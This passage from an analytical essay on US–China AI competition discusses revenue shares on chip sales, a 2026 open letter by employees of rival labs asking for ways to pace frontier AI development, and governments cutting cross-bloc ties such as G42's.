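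Taking a share of those sales gives the United States a small stake in China's spending. This does not directly change how much the American side spends, because the payment depends on what Chinese customers buy, but it makes blocking the sales more costly. If China spent its whole 22.5 in the example on these chips, the 25% share would bring the United States 5.6. Controls that halved the effect of China's spending would raise the American side's expected gain from 22.5 to 40, a benefit of 17.5 before the cost of enforcement.

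On these numbers, the revenue would not justify the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has instead defended them by arguing that China would otherwise develop its own chips and stop depending on American ones. If he is right, blocking sales would have less effect than the example assumes.

### The letter from employees of rival laboratories

Researchers also have ties across laboratories, as former colleagues and members of the same profession. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to create technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). A day later it had 1,224, and both OpenAI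 and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

This tie did reach people who decide how much effort their laboratories make. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow development.

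However, the signatories also acknowledged that any laboratory would lose too much by slowing down alone. Rivals in the model are in the same position, and could sincerely ask a government to stop them while continuing to race. The letter is therefore good evidence that people in rival companies want a common limit, but not that they have come to care more about one another's success or would reduce their own effort without such a limit.

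Ordinary employees don't set research budgets, and many own shares in their company, which gives them a reason to want it to win. They still have some influence because they can leave. Laboratories that compete for researchers may adopt policies those researchers support, much as the teams in Ramalingam and colleagues' experiment contributed more when the shared member chose them. But all four companies are American, so even a strong professional bond among the signatories would have little effect on the rivalry with Chinese laboratories.

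### Can governments make members choose?

A government that considers a tie to the rival bloc dangerous can try to cut it. Under American pressure, the Emirati AI company G42 sold its investments in Chinese companies and agreed to remove its Chinese equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. China has also enforced the separation by stopping Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI company. Governments may therefore be most likely to cut ties between the two blocs when the rivalry is most intense, which is when those ties could do most to restrain it.

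The Emirates belong to Pax Silica but still work with China in other areas, so American pressure separated one company's advanced computing from Chinese suppliers without ending the country's wider relationship with China. Vesperoni's historical cases, which run from the late Middle Ages to the present, also include many suppliers that sold to opposite sides. Governments can most easily force a member to choose a side when they control something it cannot get elsewhere, as the United States does with advanced chips.

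The effect of cutting a tie depends on what the two sides share. If they share owners, separating them raises total spending in the example from 30 to 45. If they share a supplier whose profit both count in full, giving each its own supplier could leave spending at 90, because each would still count the profit on its own purchases. Spending would fall to 45 only if the sides stopped counting that profit. A government that replaces a foreign supplier with a national champion may therefore keep the incentive to overspend while losing whatever restraint the shared relationship provided.
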